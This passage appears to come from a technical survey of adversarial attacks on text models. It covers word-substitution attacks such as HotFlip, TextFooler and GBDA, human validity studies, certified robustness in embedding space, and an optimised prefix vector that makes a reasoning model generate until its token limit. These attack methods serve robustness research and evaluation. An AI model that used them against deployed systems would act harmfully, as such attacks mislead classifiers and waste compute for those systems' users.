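Here g is the gradient of the error, α is the step size, and Proj keeps the perturbation within a radius ε. The gradient comes from the attacker's own BERT model, so the attacker needs only the target model's final labels.

T-PGD starts each next step from the perturbed vector rather than from the embedding of the decoded word, so small steps accumulate until the decoded word switches. Under the half-distance rule, if the search returned to a real word's embedding after every small step, each step would be lost and no word might ever change. The vectors that match no word are intermediate points in the search, and every candidate that the target receives is text.

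Yuan and colleagues tested T-PGD on 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three collections (short film reviews, pairs of sentences for logical inference, and news articles) against four target models. Success rates across the twelve combinations ranged from 93.6 to 99.3 per cent. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues report a matching success rate for the perturbed vectors, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so on the same inputs an attack on the vectors could beat T-PGD by at most 6.4 points and the untargeted Yelp attack by at most 2.4. A gap of 95 points therefore depends heavily on how the attacker converts vectors to words, and is not a fixed property of text.

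Part of T-PGD's success, though, comes from the decoder repeatedly rewriting sentences at random. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise of the same mean and variance, the attack on short film reviews still succeeded in 47.5 to 56.6 per cent of cases, compared with 93.6 to 97.3 per cent with the gradient. The gradient roughly doubles the success rate and keeps the sentences closer to the originals.

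The human results are weaker than those for the Yelp attack. Three judges labelled 100 original film-review sentences and 100 altered ones. They agreed with the original label for 92 per cent of the original sentences and 68 per cent of the altered ones, and average ratings for grammar and fluency fell from 4.63 to 3.52 out of 5. With only two labels, guessing would give 50 per cent, so 68 is closer to chance than to the score on the originals. Multiplying the 97 per cent success rate against BERT by 0.68 suggests that about two-thirds of attempts both changed the model's prediction and kept a label that readers would accept. This rough estimate is somewhat harsh, since the judges also disagreed with 8 per cent of the original labels.

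The trade-off depends partly on the method's settings. T-PGD's objective includes a term that rewards a decoded sentence for staying close to the input. Without this term, success on film reviews rose to between 99.4 and 100 per cent, but the similarity score against BERT fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds the text, grew from 344 to 876. Success rates from rounding or decoding attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker was allowed to change.

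### One vector in front of a reasoning model

The attacks described so far aim to change a classifier's label. Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, keep reasoning indefinitely. They optimised one vector, placed in front of a mathematics problem, and counted an attempt as a success if the model reached the limit of 4,000 tokens.

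They first tested the vector on 50 school-level problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the vector, the model reached the 4,000-token output limit on all 50 problems. Without it, the model reached the limit on 2 per cent of problems and its output averaged 921 tokens. All 50 trials used the same vector, so they show that it worked across problems, not that 50 separate searches succeeded.

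Zhang and colleagues measured the attack loss, which is how far the model is from the behaviour the attacker wants, on ten test samples. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation. This comparison is less direct than Gong and colleagues' pairs of accuracies because it uses the loss rather than the share of problems that hit the limit. Still, the return to the starting level leaves little doubt that rounding removed the effect.

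The researchers optimised two such vectors independently and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near either end, so each vector tolerated small changes. When they rounded every point on the line to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at both ends. This fits their explanation that rounding moves the vector too far.

If so, a vector that tolerates larger changes might survive rounding, and they tried to make one by adding random noise throughout the optimisation. The model's own embedding values have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the optimisation still converged with noise of up to 0.2, about ten times as long as a typical embedding. The loss after rounding remained high at every noise level, which is a little surprising if only distance matters. A likely explanation is that random noise is spread over all directions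 and barely changes the few that carry the effect, while rounding discards whatever part of the vector the chosen token lacks, which may well include those few directions.

Rounding during the search did not help either. The researchers rounded the vector every 300 steps and then resumed the optimisation. The loss jumped at each rounding and recovered afterwards, but the jumps did not shrink. They also tried choosing the nearest token by other measures of distance, including cosine similarity, and reducing the number of dimensions before rounding. None of these changes preserved the attack.

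Periodic rounding failed here, although similar ideas worked well against classifiers. The two settings differ in too many ways to identify one cause. A classifier's label can change when a score crosses a single boundary, and an attacker who may alter any word in a review has many ways to make that happen. The reasoning attack could alter only one position and had to sustain an unusual behaviour for thousands of tokens. It also returned to a token's exact embedding at each rounding, which T-PGD avoids.

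With a single position, rounding a vector tests only one of the 130,000 possible prefixes in a model with 130,000 tokens, and the token closest to a successful vector may not be the most effective one. Longer prefixes allow many more possibilities. The 100 per cent success rate holds for anyone who can supply vectors to the model. The failed rounding shows that this vector has no nearby equivalent in words, but someone who can only type might still find other text with the same effect.

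## Attacks that use only real words, and human checks on them

Rounding often fails because the attacker optimises a vector first and looks for a word afterwards. Word-substitution attacks choose among real words instead, so anyone could type the texts they produce. SemAttack and T-PGD also produce real text, but they find it by perturbing vectors.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to rank replacements rather than to build a new vector. Suppose token a stands at position i of a text. In the one-hot code, replacing it with token b moves the 1 from a's place to b's place, so the estimated rise in the error J is

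score(i, a → b) = ∂J/∂xᵢ,b − ∂J/∂xᵢ,a

In a model with an embedding table, this equals gᵢ · (e_b − e_a), where gᵢ is the gradient at the word's embedding. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every swap, which is about 12 million swaps for a 239-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000.

In the earlier two-number example, "good" is at (0.50, 0.20) and "nice" is at (0.58, 0.26). If the gradient is (3, −4), a free step of length 0.05 from "good" leads to (0.53, 0.16), which matches no word. HotFlip gives "nice" a score of 3 × 0.08 − 4 × 0.06 = 0. If "fine" were at (0.55, 0.10), it would score 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.55, and HotFlip would choose it. To change several words, HotFlip keeps a few of the most promising altered texts and recalculates the gradient after each swap.

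Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method mainly for swapping characters. They point out that when it swaps words, the top-scoring swap may replace "good" with "bad", which should change the classifier's answer. They therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. With at most two swaps per text, they found only 41 successful examples, 2 per cent of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label for "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable".

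### Neighbours in a separate set of vectors

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, reported a 97 per cent success rate on IMDB reviews. They took replacements from counter-fitted vectors, which are word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Without this adjustment, "bad" can be one of the nearest neighbours of "good". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes the method, which uses 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs from two dictionaries of word relations, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words.

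The attacker's counter-fitted vectors are independent of the target model's embeddings. Two words that are close in the attacker's vectors may be far apart in the target's embeddings, so a small norm ball in the target's embedding space may not contain the replacements the attack tries.

The attack is a genetic search that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It begins with 60 altered copies of the text. To make each copy, the program picks a word at random, finds up to eight close neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most likely in that context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. If no copy fools the classifier, the program combines pairs of copies, taking each word at random from one of the two, and alters another word in the result. Copies with a higher probability of the wrong label are more likely to be chosen for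 combining. The search stops after at most 20 rounds.

On IMDB, the successful attacks changed 14.7 per cent of words on average. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time and changed 23 per cent of words. Without the genetic search, swapping words one after another succeeded on only 52 per cent of the IMDB reviews. In one negative review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier labelled the result positive, though few readers would agree.

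The jump from 2 to 97 per cent is due partly to better searching and partly to a looser limit on swaps. Alzantot and colleagues cut their reviews to 100 words and let the attacker change up to a fifth of the words, or 20, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed two swaps.

### TextFooler on a four-word review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces the genetic search with a faster one. It first ranks the words by deleting each in turn. If F_Y is the model's probability for the correct label Y, the importance of a word w in text X is

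I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion changes the prediction, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability.

For example, suppose a classifier gives "the movie was good" a probability of 0.80 for "positive" and 0.20 for "negative" (these numbers are invented). Removing "movie" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.78, so the importance of "movie" is 0.02. Removing "good" lowers "positive" to 0.45 and raises "negative" to 0.55. Because this flips the prediction, the importance of "good" includes both changes: (0.80 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.20) = 0.70. TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and "was", and "good" is more important than "movie", so it starts with "good".

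TextFooler then collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. Suppose these include "nice", "decent" and "goodness". A part-of-speech check removes the noun "goodness". TextFooler then uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector, to compare each altered review with the original, and drops any candidate that scores below a threshold. Suppose both remaining words pass. "The movie was nice" gets 0.74 for "positive" and "the movie was decent" gets 0.46, so "decent" changes the label and the attack ends. If both words had changed the label, TextFooler would have kept the one with the higher sentence similarity. If neither had, it would have kept the one that lowered the "positive" score more and moved on to "movie".

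A reader would probably still call the review positive with "decent" as the replacement, but might not agree that it means the same thing. A real example is harder to judge. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from "negative" with 83.9 per cent confidence to "positive" with 99.8 per cent.

### Sampling text from a distribution

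Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) returned to gradients with a method called GBDA, described in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. GBDA optimises a distribution over texts rather than a single altered text. It does this by adjusting a table Θ with one row for each position and one column for each vocabulary token, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities.

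Drawing a token is an abrupt choice and has no gradient. During the search, GBDA therefore replaces each draw with a set of weights:

πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

Here gᵢⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and T is a "temperature". The model receives the weighted average of all token embeddings. With weights of 0.7 on "good" and 0.3 on "nice", the two-number example gives (0.524, 0.218), which again matches no token's embedding. As T approaches zero, almost all the weight falls on a single token.

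The objective combines the classifier's error with a fluency term from a language model and a penalty for drifting from the original meaning, as estimated by a second model. After optimising the table, the attacker draws real tokens from it, tests the resulting text on the classifier, and draws again if the text doesn't fool it. Guo and colleagues warn that some draws fail even when the optimisation has gone well. This is a milder version of the rounding problem, and the attacker can draw many texts, whereas rounding gives only one.

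The reported accuracies are for the sampled text. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent on news topics and from 93.0 to 3.0 per cent on IMDB. Tuning the method can take a lot of compute, however. *SPARTA* (2025), which uses GBDA as a baseline on a different task, reports that a search for good settings took about 31 hours on 24 A100 processors.

### TextFooler's headline, then and since

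Jin and colleagues summarised their results by saying that TextFooler cut the accuracy of almost all target models to below 10 per cent while changing less than 20 per cent of the words. That holds for most of the older networks they tested, but BERT's accuracy fell below 10 per cent only on Yelp reviews, where it was 6.6 per cent. On the other four classification datasets, it was between 11.5 and 19.3 per cent after the attack. These are still very large losses, since BERT's accuracy had started between 86.0 and 97.8 per cent.

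These results also date from 2019 and are for a model with 110 million parameters. Researchers still use TextFooler on models of this kind, for example in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which compares defences for BERT. How weak a model looks depends heavily on the attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded against one BERT classifier 66.7 per cent of the time, while another substitution attack, A2T, succeeded 25.4 per cent of the time.

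Work on large language models has partly moved away from swapping words by rule. One attack tested in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instructs the model itself to replace words with synonyms, and tries up to twenty times. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares synonym swapping with attacks in which a language model rewrites the whole query. The rewrites succeeded more often and had much lower perplexity, while the swaps produced queries that real users would be unlikely to write. Low perplexity shows that a text is fluent, but it doesn't show that the text has kept its meaning. TextFooler's 2019 figures are a poor guide to current models and could overstate or understate their vulnerability, because the figures come from a much smaller model and substitution sets leave out the rewrites that now work best.

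### Whether readers accept the replacements

The studies that introduced these attacks also tested the altered texts on people, with encouraging results. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of the answers matched the original label. Jin and colleagues used two judges for each task. On short film reviews, the judges' labels for altered and original sentences agreed 92 per cent of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1.

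Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that the question about similarity was too easy. Two long passages that differ in three words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. The researchers took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted. They asked ten paid workers per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and required a score of at least 4 for a valid attack.

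TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's examples and 32 per cent of the genetic attack's. Workers who saw original and TextFooler sentences mixed together could tell which ones a computer had altered 69.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

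In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that single word swaps preserved meaning in context. Only 24 per cent of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13 per cent for PWWS, which uses synonyms from WordNet, and 7 and 3 per cent for two attacks that use BERT's own suggestions. If an attack is valid only when all its swaps are, and a share q of swaps is valid, then an attack with i swaps is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, that gives 24 per cent for one swap and about 6 per cent for two. Averaging over the number of swaps in real attacks, Hauser and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 4 per cent of successful attacks preserve meaning.

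The formula assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. But valid swaps may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. If q were 48 per cent in half the texts and zero in the rest, the average would still be 24 per cent, but about 12 per cent of two-swap attacks would be valid instead of 6.

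A larger study found more favourable results for TextFooler. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people sentiment texts from nine word-based attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8 per cent of the original texts and 71.9 per cent of the altered ones. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a masked language model, the figure was 55.4 per cent, close to guessing. For TextFooler it was 85.9 per cent, not significantly different from the figure for the originals.

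The studies disagree largely because some test whether readers would still give the text the same label, while others test whether the new words keep the meaning. "The movie was decent" keeps the label of "the movie was good" but loses some of its meaning. For a sentiment classifier, the label arguably matters more, since it is what the experiment scores. Morris and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.6 per cent for TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews. That rate falls to roughly 74 per cent if readers' labels decide which texts are valid, and to about 3.5 per cent, on Hauser and colleagues' most favourable estimate, if readers must accept every swap. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different models and datasets.

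Using only real words removes one source of exaggeration, inputs that nobody could type. But as with rounded text, a word swap that changes the correct answer still counts as a successful attack.

What counts as a valid text also depends on the attacker's purpose. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study recognised 60.3 per cent of altered texts as the work of a computer. Being recognised that way would spoil a phishing email, which has to look natural to its victim. In an opposite example from Morris and colleagues, people share an illegal copy of a document with readers who know it has been altered and don't mind.

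### What the substitution sets contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the replacement lists. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS pools the synonyms from all senses of a word. In the review "I highly recommend it", WordNet's synonym for the intended sense of "recommend" is "commend". The pooled list also contains "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense. Substituting "urge" produces the unnatural sentence "I highly urge it".

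One study examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT news classifier, which together replaced 26,600 words. Only about 20 per cent of the replacements were synonyms for the word's intended sense. Another 75.4 per cent were synonyms for a different sense, and about 4 per cent were other forms of the same word. A program chose the intended sense of each word, so its mistakes may have put some good replacements in the wrong group.

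Lists of replacement words that don't come from a dictionary contained even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and generated 30 candidate replacements for each in three ways.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT fills a blank | BERT reconstructs the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms, other sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
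| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting removed the antonyms, but most words don't have 30 synonyms, so a list of 30 has to include other words. BERT generates words that fit the gap, and both "good" and "awful" fit in "the movie was ___". WordNet may not list every acceptable replacement, and no human judges rated the group in the bottom row, so that row does not prove that 27 or more candidates are useless. Chiang and Lee describe the words in that group as mostly unrelated to the original.

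The filters meant to catch bad candidates also have weaknesses. Cosine similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it is little better than chance at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one, because a word's vector is the same in every sentence. Similarity scores from sentence encoders barely change when a few words are replaced. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave scores about as high as replacing them with synonyms.

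### The price of stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters. They asked people which similarity scores correspond to preserved meaning, and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any swap that added an error detected by LanguageTool, but did not change the search. The table gives the average meaning score out of 5 and the attack's success rate against BERT.

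| Dataset | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, stricter filters | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

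The attack success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, mostly because of the word threshold. On IMDB, removing that threshold while keeping the other two filters raised the rate from 13.9 to 87.1 per cent, whereas removing the grammar check instead raised it only to 15.0 per cent.

Filters can also distort comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same filters, the genetic search had the slightly higher success rate, at 95.0 against 91.1 per cent under the loose filters and 12.0 against 10.6 per cent under the strict ones. TextFooler's higher reported rate had come from looser filters, although TextFooler needs far fewer queries.

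The stricter attack still lets some poor texts through. Chiang and Lee deliberately made an average of 4.37 verbs ungrammatical in each of 1,039 grammatical news texts, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text. Different forms of a word also tend to have very similar vectors, so a high threshold for word similarity favours them. The surviving attacks often change only the form of a word, such as "skip the film" becoming "skip the films". These attacks expose a real weakness in the classifier, but not a weakness to synonyms.

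The filters also reject good texts. Hauser and colleagues object that workers accepted many swaps that scored below the new thresholds, so the 10.6 per cent success rate probably excludes some valid attacks. No single threshold can accept every acceptable swap and reject every unacceptable one, because their scores overlap.

Human checks don't depend on a threshold. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, reports a human check alongside its success rates. Three annotators read 300 pairs of texts, and the study concludes that at least 92 per cent of the rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic. Staying on topic is a looser standard than keeping the same meaning.

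Having people check every candidate during a search would be impractical. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per judgement and collected ten judgements for each example. TextFooler sends BERT an average of 1,134 queries for one IMDB review, so checking them all at that rate would cost about $680 per review. Checking only the final texts is affordable, but it can only remove successes. If readers reject the one text that an attack found, another wording they would accept may still fool the model, so the corrected success rate is a lower limit on the model's weakness.

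## What mathematical guarantees in embedding space say about text

Unlike an attack, a certificate covers every input in its region, but its value for text depends on which words the region contains. The proof is equally sound whether a region in embedding space contains thousands of alternative words or only the original.

### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measured robustness as a distance. The maximal safe radius of a text is the distance from its embedding to the nearest vector at which the classifier changes its prediction. It is the largest ε for which

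f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The researchers choose which word vectors may move and hold the others fixed. If only "good" may move in "the movie was good", the region is a ball around its vector. The definition compares predictions with each other, not with the correct label, so a classifier that called every review positive would have an unlimited radius.

Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for networks of realistic size. La Malfa and colleagues therefore computed lower and upper bounds on it.

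The lower bound comes from adapted versions of two existing programs, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones such as LSTMs. Both programs pass a whole region through the network instead of a single vector, starting with a box that encloses the ball. At each layer, they replace the curved activation function with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it over the range of possible inputs, because straight lines are easy to carry forward to the next layer. At the output, the program compares the lowest possible score for the predicted label with the highest possible score for any other. If the predicted label's score is still higher, the radius is safe, and the program searches for the largest radius that passes this test. Because the lines enclose more than the network can output, the certified radius may be much smaller than the true one.

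The upper bound comes from real words. Any altered text that changes the prediction proves that the safe radius is no larger than the distance to that text. To find such texts, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The first level of the tree changes one word, the second level changes two, and so on. At each node the program tries random replacements from the word's 1,000 or 10,000 nearest neighbours and records the largest drop in the classifier's confidence, Q. It then expands the node with the highest value of

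Q/N + α√(2 ln N′ / N)

where N counts visits to the node, N′ counts visits to its parent, and α sets how much the search favours neglected branches. A part-of-speech filter removes replacements that would break the grammar.

The table gives results for single-word changes with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. Distances are fractions of the embedding's diameter, the greatest possible distance between two words.

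| Texts | Certified radius (lower bound) | Words with a replacement that changes the prediction | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.951 |
| AG News articles | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.898 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 |
| Short news items | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 |

The upper bounds look very large mostly because the researchers entered the full diameter, 1, whenever their search found no replacement that changed the prediction. For the film-review sentences, if 37.4 per cent of words had a replacement that changed the prediction, at an average distance u, then 0.374u + 0.626 = 0.646, so u is about 0.05. The other rows give roughly the same distance. Where a real word could change the prediction, it typically lay about 5 per cent of the diameter away, about seven times the average certified radius for the film-review sentences.

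Part of that sevenfold gap comes from the loose straight-line bounds. Another part may come from real failures at vectors that match no word, which would keep the safe radius small even if every nearby word were harmless. The two bounds alone aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

Some of the replacements the search found expose obvious mistakes. For example, a classifier changed "this is art paying homage to art" from positive to negative when "graffiti" replaced "art". Others are less clearly mistakes. Replacing "many" with "worst" in a positive IMDB review made the prediction negative, and a reader might well agree. The upper bound still holds, since the safe radius concerns any change of prediction, but a small radius is not always a fault. La Malfa and colleagues also found that LSTMs, unlike convolutional networks, were less stable when the change came in the first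 few words, and that longer texts generally had larger safe radii.

### Empty certificates and full ones

Suppose a program certifies that a classifier's prediction for a review stays the same within a radius of 0.05 around "good", and the nearest other word, "nice", is 0.3 away. The ball contains no word but "good", so the certificate doesn't guarantee robustness to any word replacement. It would be just as valid if replacing "good" with "nice" made the classifier call the review negative. The radius would have to be six times as large to include even "nice".

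The film-review sentences with GloVe vectors resemble this example. Before division by the diameter, the average certified radius is 0.053, and by the calculation above, the replacements that changed the prediction were about 0.38 away. Some of the balls could still contain a nearer word that doesn't change the prediction, but the average radius is far smaller than the typical distance to a word that does.

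Replacing several words makes the problem worse. In the L2 norm, n replacements at a distance of 0.3 each put the new text 0.3√n away, so the certified radius must be at least 0.42 to cover two replacements and 0.52 to cover three. But the certified radius shrinks as more words change, because the proof must hold while they all vary at once. On AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, it fell from 0.040 for one word to 0.020 for two and 0.013 for three.

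In the opposite case, the certified radius exceeds the diameter of the whole embedding space, as La Malfa and colleagues found for some IMDB reviews. They used a 10-dimensional embedding trained together with the classifier and scaled every coordinate to between 0 and 1, so no two words can be more than √10, or 3.16, apart. The certified radius averaged 2.13 with a standard deviation of 1.26, so a fair number of cases exceeded 3.16. In those cases, the ball around a word contains all 88,587 words in the vocabulary, and no replacement, sensible or not, can change the prediction.

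A ball in embedding space is enough to give this guarantee about text, which is the strongest possible for a single word. Certificates with a radius below the diameter can still cover many words. The corners of a 10-dimensional unit cube are 1.58 from its centre, so a ball of average size around a word near the centre would contain the entire vocabulary.

Whether such stability is desirable depends on the text. In a long review with many evaluative words, no single word should determine the verdict, but in "the movie was good", the word "good" does.

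### Why radii are hard to compare

The size of a certified radius depends on the scale of the embeddings. If someone multiplied every embedding by 10 and divided the weights of the next layer by 10, the classifier would label every text as before, but a certified radius of 0.05 would become 0.5. The distance to the nearest word would also grow from 0.3 to 3, so the certified region would still contain no other word.

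The embeddings that La Malfa and colleagues used differ widely in scale, as those of older language models do. Their original diameters range from 0.61, for a 100-dimensional embedding trained with the classifier, to 21.15, for a 25-dimensional one trained on Twitter posts. A radius of 0.05 is therefore about 8 per cent of the smallest diameter and 0.2 per cent of the largest.

Dividing by the diameter removes the effect of uniform scaling, but not the effect of dimension. When every coordinate is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L2 diameter of a d-dimensional embedding is √d. When the researchers went from 5 to 100 dimensions on film-review sentences, the certified radius fell from 0.623 to 0.023, a factor of 27. As a share of the diameter, it fell by a factor of about 120. The extra factor of 4.5 is √(100/5), the growth in the diameter, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

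La Malfa and colleagues conclude that models with small embeddings are more robust, and report that their search over real words supports this, so part of the decline is probably genuine. But small embeddings can also make poor classifiers, and a model whose output hardly changes with its input will have large safe radii. On AG News, which has four topics, the 5-dimensional model was only 41.4 per cent accurate, against 77.9 per cent for the 100-dimensional one.

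Counter-fitting the embeddings raises a similar difficulty. It doubled the certified radius of the 5-dimensional AG News model from 0.072 to 0.145, but it also moves the words, so the larger ball does not necessarily contain more of them. The certified radius divided by the distance to the nearest acceptable replacement would be more useful, because rescaling the embeddings does not change this ratio, and a value below 1 means that the ball contains no such replacement. La Malfa and colleagues themselves warn that for embeddings such as GloVe, especially with many dimensions, a single distance loses too much information to show which changes matter.

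### Objections to proofs over balls

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that vectors matching no word can also block a proof. They draw a safe region around a word, with some acceptable replacements inside it and others further out. Between the two groups is a small patch of vectors that fool the classifier but correspond to no word. Verification programs use convex regions, which have no holes or dents, so the region cannot grow around the patch to reach the other replacements. Regions with more complicated shapes could avoid the patch, but they require too much computation. The certificate therefore covers only a small region, even though the model may handle every nearby word correctly.

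They also object that stability in a ball is a poor substitute for understanding language. They trained small networks on film-review sentences to be provably stable within an L-infinity radius of 0.001 or 0.01, then tested them on sentences containing negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. On mixed sentiment, the fully connected networks' accuracy fell from 47.1 per cent with ordinary training to 29.2 and 28.2 per cent. The convolutional networks improved on negation, from 37.5 to 49.5 and 47.2 per cent, but remained below the 50 per cent expected from guessing randomly between two labels. A BERT classifier without robust training scored 79.3 per cent on negation, 69.7 on mixed sentiment and about 84.5 on sarcasm.

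The experiment shows that stability in a ball doesn't give a network these skills. It is weaker evidence against guarantees in general. The balls were tiny compared with the embedding's diameter of about 3.17 and may have contained no replacement words, and the researchers did not test networks trained on regions that contain real synonyms. A guarantee about synonyms also doesn't cover sarcasm, so failing on sarcasm doesn't refute it.

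In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) study the same mismatch for whole sentences and call it the "embedding gap". An encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and they verify a small network that classifies these vectors, so the proof does not cover the encoder. One of their tasks is to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully.

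The researchers measured the share of regions for which a program could complete the proof, and how well those regions captured new sentences with the same meaning. Small balls were easy to verify but contained few or no other sentences, and enlarging them to capture more made them harder to verify. To improve this trade-off, the researchers wrote or generated variants of each sentence and enclosed their vectors in a box, rotated to fit them more closely. These boxes were both easier to verify and better at capturing new sentences. After comparing volumes, the researchers attributed the gain partly to a better size and partly to a better shape.

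Even a region built from real sentences can contain sentences that should have different labels. A language model asked to rephrase one of the original sentences, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the vectors for both sentences lie in a verified region, the proof guarantees that both get the same label, so one of them is mislabeled.

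### Regions built from the allowed words

For word substitutions, researchers can avoid certifying a region that contains no substitute words by starting with the substitution set and choosing a region that contains all of it. For example, if the original word's embedding is (1, 1) and its two allowed substitutes are at (2, 3) and (3, 1), a box spanning 1 to 3 on each axis contains all three.

The convex hull of the three allowed words is the triangle between them, with an area of 2. The smallest box with sides parallel to the axes runs from 1 to 3 in both directions, with an area of 4. A ball around the original word needs a radius of √5 to reach the word at (2, 3), so its area is 5π, or about 15.7. Each region contains all three words, so a proof over any of these regions covers every replacement in the set.

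The additional points can still make the proof fail. Let the classifier be right whenever its score is positive, and let the score be 5.5 − x₁ − x₂. The three words score 3.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the classifier is right on all of them. The lowest score in the triangle is also 0.5, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a convex hull at one of the corners. But the box has a corner at (3, 3), where no allowed word lies, and the proof over the box fails because the score there is −0.5.

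The ball passes this test, with a minimum of about 0.34, because it doesn't extend as far as (3, 3). It fails when the score is x₁ − 0.5. The words then score 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the box and the triangle both pass, but the ball extends to (−1.24, 1), where the score is −1.74. A smaller area usually helps, but the direction of the excess also matters.

A proof that a model is robust throughout a region of embedding space also holds for every allowed word substitution in that region, even though the region includes points that match no word. If the proof can't be completed, the model's robustness to those substitutions remains undecided, because the failure may come from a point that matches no word.

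*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* uses boxes together with interval bound propagation, a simpler relative of the methods in CNN-Cert. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. For a linear layer with weights a and bias b, an input interval with centre c and half-width r gives an output interval with

centre = a · c + b, half-width = |a| · r

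To pass an interval through an increasing function, the program only has to apply the function to both endpoints. When two uncertain numbers are multiplied, as in an LSTM or an attention layer, the limits of the result are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. The Stanford researchers worked out these rules for the language models of the time. Finally, the program checks whether the correct label scores highest even in the worst case.

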